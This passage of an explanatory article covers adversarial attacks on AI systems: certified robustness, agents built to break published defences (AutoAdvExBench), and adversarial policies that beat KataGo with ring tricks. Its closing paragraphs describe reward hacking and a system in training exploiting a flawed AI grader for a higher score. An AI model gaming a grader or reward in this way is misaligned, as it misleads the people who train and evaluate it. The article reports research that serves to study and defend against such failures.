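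The larger shape comes from simplifying the network's basic switch, the ReLU, which passes positive numbers on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If a ReLU's input can lie anywhere between −1 and 3, its graph is a bent line, which Wong and Kolter replace with the triangle that encloses it. For an input of 1, the true output is 1, but the triangle allows anything from 1 to 1.5. This slack can build up from layer to layer, so developers have to train the network to keep the final shape small.

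The method's only possible error is failing to prove that a safe label is safe. Suppose "stop sign" leads "speed limit" by 2 points on the original photograph. If the lead is still at least 0.5 everywhere in the larger shape, the label is safe. If the bound allows the lead to fall to −0.3, the method proves nothing, but the label may still be safe because there may be no real picture that produces that score. Used as a detector, the method catches every adversarial example within the limit but raises some false alarms.

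Certificates still cover only small changes. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* says that the guarantees of randomised smoothing, a later method, typically cover changes smaller than ones people already can't see, and take a lot of computation. The method adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes a vote among the resulting labels. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 and one label wins 99% of the vote, the guarantee covers a total change of 0.25 × 2.33 ≈ 0.58. The 2.33 is the point on a standard bell curve with 99% of the area below it, and the total change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In a colour picture with 150,528 values, each value can then move by 0.0015 if the change is spread evenly, which is less than half of one brightness step in an ordinary image file.

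The software that checks such proofs can be faulty too. Talluri reports that a test suite called SoundnessBench exposed bugs in three established verification programs.

### Song's pedestrian

A certificate doesn't need a mathematical definition of "pedestrian", though Dawn Song objected that none exists. It proves that the network gives the same label to an image x and to x + δ for every small change δ, whether or not that label is right. A network that labels every picture "empty road" would be certified for changes of any size, but a car that relied on it would hit pedestrians.

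Developers partly close this gap by counting only the test pictures that a person has labelled and the network gets right. The person's label replaces the missing definition, but there is no label for a pedestrian in an unfamiliar costume whom nobody has photographed and labelled. Proving instead that the car never hits any solid object would not help, because someone would then have to show that the car's software correctly recognises solid objects from its sensor readings.

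Recent evidence suggests that the gap matters in practice. For *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures, each of which made two of four top adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers confidently disagree. One might label a picture a lion, for example, and the other a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. They mostly agreed with one another, and the majority view of the other participants predicted an individual's answer about 86% of the time. Each classifier's label matched that answer between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, which is roughly chance.

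That last result is less damning than it sounds. When two classifiers disagree about a picture with two possible labels, exactly one of them matches a given person's choice, so their average agreement with people had to be 50%. A more informative test used 17 other robust classifiers that had not been used to make the pictures. They matched people's choices 67.3% of the time, while people matched each other 81.3% of the time. These classifiers had no certificates, but a certificate would not have changed the labels they gave.

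Song's objection therefore holds against the claim that a proof could make a car safe. But certificates are still useful because they rule out one kind of sabotage, even if the car can make mistakes when nobody is attacking it.

### New defences and automated attackers

Researchers have kept proposing defences that rely on randomness or on cleaning the picture since 2018, and some have failed much as earlier ones did. One popular approach, diffusion purification, adds noise to a picture and then removes it with an image generator, in the hope of removing the perturbation too. Talluri reports that diffusion purification's robustness collapsed once researchers computed the gradients correctly and sampled the randomness properly.

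In September 2026, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues reported in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without any adversarial training, slightly above the leaderboard's record. Their network passes signals between units that behave like coupled oscillators and start in random states. The main test was a white-box attack that averaged gradients over 20 random draws. But when the researchers made adversarial examples on an ordinary network and transferred them to their own, accuracy fell to 70.59%. This black-box attack was more effective than the white-box one, which is one of the warning signs from 2018.

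Other checks were more reassuring. An attack that uses no gradients left accuracy at 81.81%, and attacks with more steps did more damage, as expected. Still, a model's robust accuracy can't exceed its lowest accuracy under any permitted attack, so the true value is at most about 70.6%, below the record. Habibi and colleagues accept that stronger attacks may lower it further. Letting each oscillator move in four dimensions instead of two also reduced robust accuracy to 0.03%. They take this as a sign that robustness needs tightly constrained oscillators, but the results could look much the same if the two-dimensional version merely hid its gradients better.

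Checking claims like these takes expert time, but AI agents may soon do much of the work. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench* to test whether agents can break published defences. They started with more than 600,000 papers and ended up with 51 implementations they could run, then added 24 tidied-up versions written as teaching exercises. An agent gets a defence's code and 1,000 pictures, which it must alter within the usual limit. The agent succeeds if the defence's accuracy falls below half its normal level.

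In the first version of the study, the best agent on real code, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 defences. It got 31 running in a usable form, obtained gradients for 22, and made a simple one-step attack work on 13. When gradients were obfuscated, it never found the right fix. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that version did not have.

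In the final version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences, and that all the agents together broke 37% of those defences and 87% of the exercises. These scores come from models more than a year old, and today's agents would probably do considerably better. In 2026, researchers used an agent running on Claude Code to devise new white-box attacks on language models. These attacks outperformed all of the more than 30 existing methods the researchers tested.

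## His later reporting and the Go program that could be beaten

Hutson returned to the subject in *Science* in May 2019, in an article that MIT News lists under his name. It covered a new explanation, that small changes may fool a classifier because they carry real information that people cannot see. The explanation came from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019). Aleksander Madry, whom Hutson had quoted the year before, was a co-author.

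Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. With two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if E[y·f(x)] is above zero, meaning its value tends to go with the right label. It is robust if it stays useful after an attacker makes the worst permitted perturbation. Ears and tails are robust features. Ilyas and colleagues argue that photographs also contain many useful features that are not robust, and that networks learn them because ordinary training rewards anything that predicts the label.

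To test this, they took each training photograph in CIFAR-10, say one of a dog, and altered it slightly until an ordinary classifier labelled it a cat. They then trained a new network on the altered photographs, using labels like "cat" that looked wrong to a person, and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. When they had picked the wrong labels at random, the new network got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% for a network trained normally.

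In a stricter version, each class had one fixed wrong label, so every dog was labelled a cat. A network that learned the visible shapes would then call real dogs cats and fail almost completely. The trained network still got 43.7% right, so it must have learned from the perturbations. Guessing among CIFAR-10's ten labels would be right only 10% of the time, although a commenter on Slashdot's *Scientists Help Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Hackers* compared the result to flipping a coin. The Slashdot post, which summarises Hutson's article at length, gives the result as "nearly half the time".

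Hutson also reported a possible defence. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training pictures so that they kept mainly the features an adversarially trained network used. He wrote that attacks succeeded 50% of the time against a network trained on the new pictures, compared with 95% of the time against one trained on the originals. The method still required adversarial training first, to produce the network that filtered the pictures.

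The finding helps to explain why one adversarial example often fools several networks, because networks trained on similar photographs probably learn the same hidden patterns. It doesn't explain every case, though. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that another researcher had built adversarial examples from which a network could learn nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", blind spots in one set of weights. Slashdot's summary also suggests that stickers may make a stop sign subtly resemble a speed limit sign, but this is a guess, because the experiment used faint changes to photographs and no stickers.

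Bo Li, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois who had no part in the work, called it a "useful and good research direction" that needed more work, according to the Siebel School's *Scientists Help Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Hackers* (2019). Hutson (2019) described Li's own defence, for speech recognition, in *AI Defends Itself Against Malicious Messages Hidden in Speech*, written for *Nature* the same month. Her program transcribes a whole recording, then transcribes part of it separately, and raises an alarm if the two versions don't match.

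### How a weak player beats KataGo

In July 2024 Hutson, who had earlier reported on classifiers, wrote about the board game Go for *Nature*. *Scientific American* reprinted the article as *Can AI Be Superhuman?* In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones, removing it from the board, by filling every empty point next to it.

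KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, normally beats the best humans easily. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then simulates how the game might continue after the promising moves. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of continuations simulated before each move. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself.

The turtle's makers could adjust its texture freely, but someone who wants to fool KataGo can change the board only by making legal moves. The Go equivalent of an adversarial example is therefore an adversarial policy, a way of playing trained to make one particular AI opponent fail. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained one against KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023).

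Their program, the adversary, repeatedly played against a copy of KataGo that did not learn from the games. When the adversary searched ahead, it ran KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights or gradients. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it learned to win.

The adversary first learned to get KataGo to pass at the wrong moment, which ended the game early and exploited a technicality in the scoring rules that computers use. The researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule and resumed training, and the adversary found a better trick, which *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) explains. The adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of connected stones around a small group of the adversary's own, then slowly surrounds the ring from the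 outside. KataGo's network rates the ring as almost indestructible, so KataGo does not defend it until it is too late, and the adversary captures the whole ring. A human in KataGo's position could capture the small group inside first.

The adversary won 97% of games against KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 visits, and 72% when KataGo used ten million. The adversary used only 600 visits, and its training took about a tenth as much computing as KataGo's. Yet it plays Go badly, and human amateurs can beat it, even though KataGo beats human champions.

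People can also copy the trick. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then repeatedly beat KataGo and another superhuman program, Leela Zero, without a computer's help. Other players have since used the ring against other programs. The weakness therefore extends beyond KataGo, and exploiting it does not require an exact sequence of moves that only a machine could find.

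### The three defences

Hutson asked in his article whether this was a one-off. He reported on a follow-up study, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), which tested three defences and trained new adversaries against each. His percentages match the paper's, but they come from rather different contests.

| Defence | Adversary's win rate | Defender's visits per move | Type of attack | Adversary's training, as a share of the defender's |
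|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on known attack positions | 91% | 512 | Unwise gift of two stones | 6% |
| Nine rounds of repeated training | 81% | 512 | Ring | 5% |
| A different kind of network | 78% | 65,536 | Ring | 467% |

KataGo's developers had already adopted the first defence. From December 2022 they started a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions that contained rings. The retrained program reliably beat the original adversary. The new adversary that won 91% of games used a different trick, in which KataGo gives up two stones as if it could then capture one back. Go forbids any move that recreates an earlier position, and here that rule blocks the recapture and brings a dead group of the adversary's back to life. KataGo makes this mistake although its network receives information about which moves the rule forbids. Giving up the stones would have gained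 it nothing even without the rule.

The gift trick works less well when KataGo searches more. Rings remained more effective. Another new adversary used them to beat KataGo's May 2024 version in 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. By then the developers had added examples of both the gift and newer rings to KataGo's training.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo against it, much like adversarial training with pictures. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries. Hutson credits the 81% win rate to "the final one" in this contest, but in the paper it belongs to a new adversary, trained afterwards from an earlier starting point. That adversary won only 4% of games once KataGo had 4,096 visits. The ninth-round adversary still won 59% at that setting and 42% at 65,536 visits. Repeated training therefore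 helped against some attacks when KataGo had enough time to search.

The third defence tested whether the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods and so might judge a large ring by its parts. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant points directly. It was weaker than KataGo, although they estimated that it reached the level of top humans with 32,768 visits. It still lost to the ring attack. Most of the computing behind the 467% in the table had gone into the original adversary, and adapting that adversary to the new program took less computing than training the program did.

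This makes the convolutional design an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues instead suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against itself may never see an opponent exploit a ring, but they did not test that explanation. Their results do show that the defences generalised narrowly, since a program that had learned to handle one kind of ring still lost to the next. The rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them, which hardly matters to a human defender.

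In August 2026 the Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz, in *Go Lives*, that the ring no longer works against KataGo, because the developers train it on any position it gets wrong. Morse was describing players who try the ring. The 2023 version of KataGo had also learned to beat the ring, but it lost to adversaries trained specifically against that version. Morse believes that KataGo has many other weaknesses, most of them harder for a person to understand. In July 2026 the world's top player, Shin Jinseo, beat KataGo by two games to one, but he had a two-stone head start and, according to Morse, did not use an adversarial strategy.

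### Superhuman on average

Adam Gleave, who heads the research organisation FAR AI and co-wrote both Go studies, told Hutson that such vulnerabilities "will be difficult to eliminate". He thought researchers were unlikely to fix similar weaknesses in chatbot safeguards soon if they could not fix them in a game as simple as Go.

There are good reasons to treat Go as an easy test. An attacker has few options on each turn, the program is on average far better than any human, and anyone can describe the first weakness to be fixed. But Go programs learn in an unusual way, by playing against themselves. If that causes the weakness, the ring may provide little evidence about systems that learn from human examples. Tseng and colleagues thought a full defence might be possible with many more attacks to train on, because learning to beat any one attack took little computing. In their repeated training,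 finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them.

David Wu, who first developed KataGo, told Hutson that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". The average depends on which opponents a program faces, and an attacker can choose to play it again and again. Suppose KataGo, without any of the defences, won every game against ordinary opponents and 3% of games against the adversary. It would win about 99.9% of its games overall if it met the adversary once in a thousand games, but only 3% if every opponent learned the trick.

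Tseng and colleagues propose a stricter standard. A program fails if a person of ordinary skill who took over at some point in a game would consistently and deliberately do much better. All the programs they tested failed. Gleave told Hutson that his group had started to say "typically superhuman".

Huan Zhang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois who did not work on the study, said the main lesson for him was that "we do not fully understand the AI systems we build today", though the results might seem to suggest that people will keep important advantages over AI for some time. Stephen Casper of MIT, who was also not involved, thought the study was some of the strongest evidence yet that it is hard to make advanced models behave reliably.

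These comments show how the emphasis had changed since 2018. The traffic examples in the earlier story raised the question of what a malicious person might do to a car, and the 2019 article still had "hackers" in its headline. Nobody gains much by cheating KataGo, and Hutson used it to ask whether a system that outperforms people can be relied on at all, although he also mentioned attacks with "nefarious purposes". The Go result only partly supports this worry about reliability, because dangerous rings rarely arise in human games unless someone tries to make one.

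### What Hutson has said himself

The judgements in these articles come mostly from the researchers Hutson interviewed. He gave his own view in 2023, a year before the Go article, on a podcast about his *New Yorker* piece "Can We Stop Runaway AI?" In WhoWhatWhy's transcript, *Are We Creating the Species That Will Replace Us?*, he says machine learning models find such subtle patterns in so much data that nobody is sure exactly how they work. "It's like you can't peer inside them to see their gears," he says, so they keep surprising even the people who build them.

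His other main concern was that a system might meet a goal in a way nobody intended. A household robot told to fetch coffee as quickly as possible might run through a wall or step on the cat. He also described systems that find shortcuts to a reward without doing what their developers wanted, which he compared to teaching to the test. He argued that a more intelligent system would be better at finding such loopholes, and that even one trying to help could cause extinction. He illustrated this with a well-known thought experiment in which a machine asked to make as many paperclips as possible turns people into paperclips.

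Hutson doubted that better instructions would solve the problem, since nobody can list every exception in advance and people disagree about values. He called some of the catastrophic scenarios hypothetical and said that AI might never match people in most domains, though he saw no sign of progress slowing. He also warned against drawing broad conclusions from games, since a computer's skill at chess doesn't mean it can do anything else well.

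The coffee robot goes wrong because its instructions left out the cat. It has no opponent and may see the room perfectly well. In the adversarial attacks, by contrast, the turtle's makers changed what a classifier saw, and the Go adversary steered KataGo into positions that it misjudged. The two problems can occur together when developers use one AI system to grade another. Gleave and colleagues point out that if the grader has weaknesses like KataGo's, the system in training can attack it without any hacker involved, earning a higher score by exploiting those weaknesses than by doing its task.
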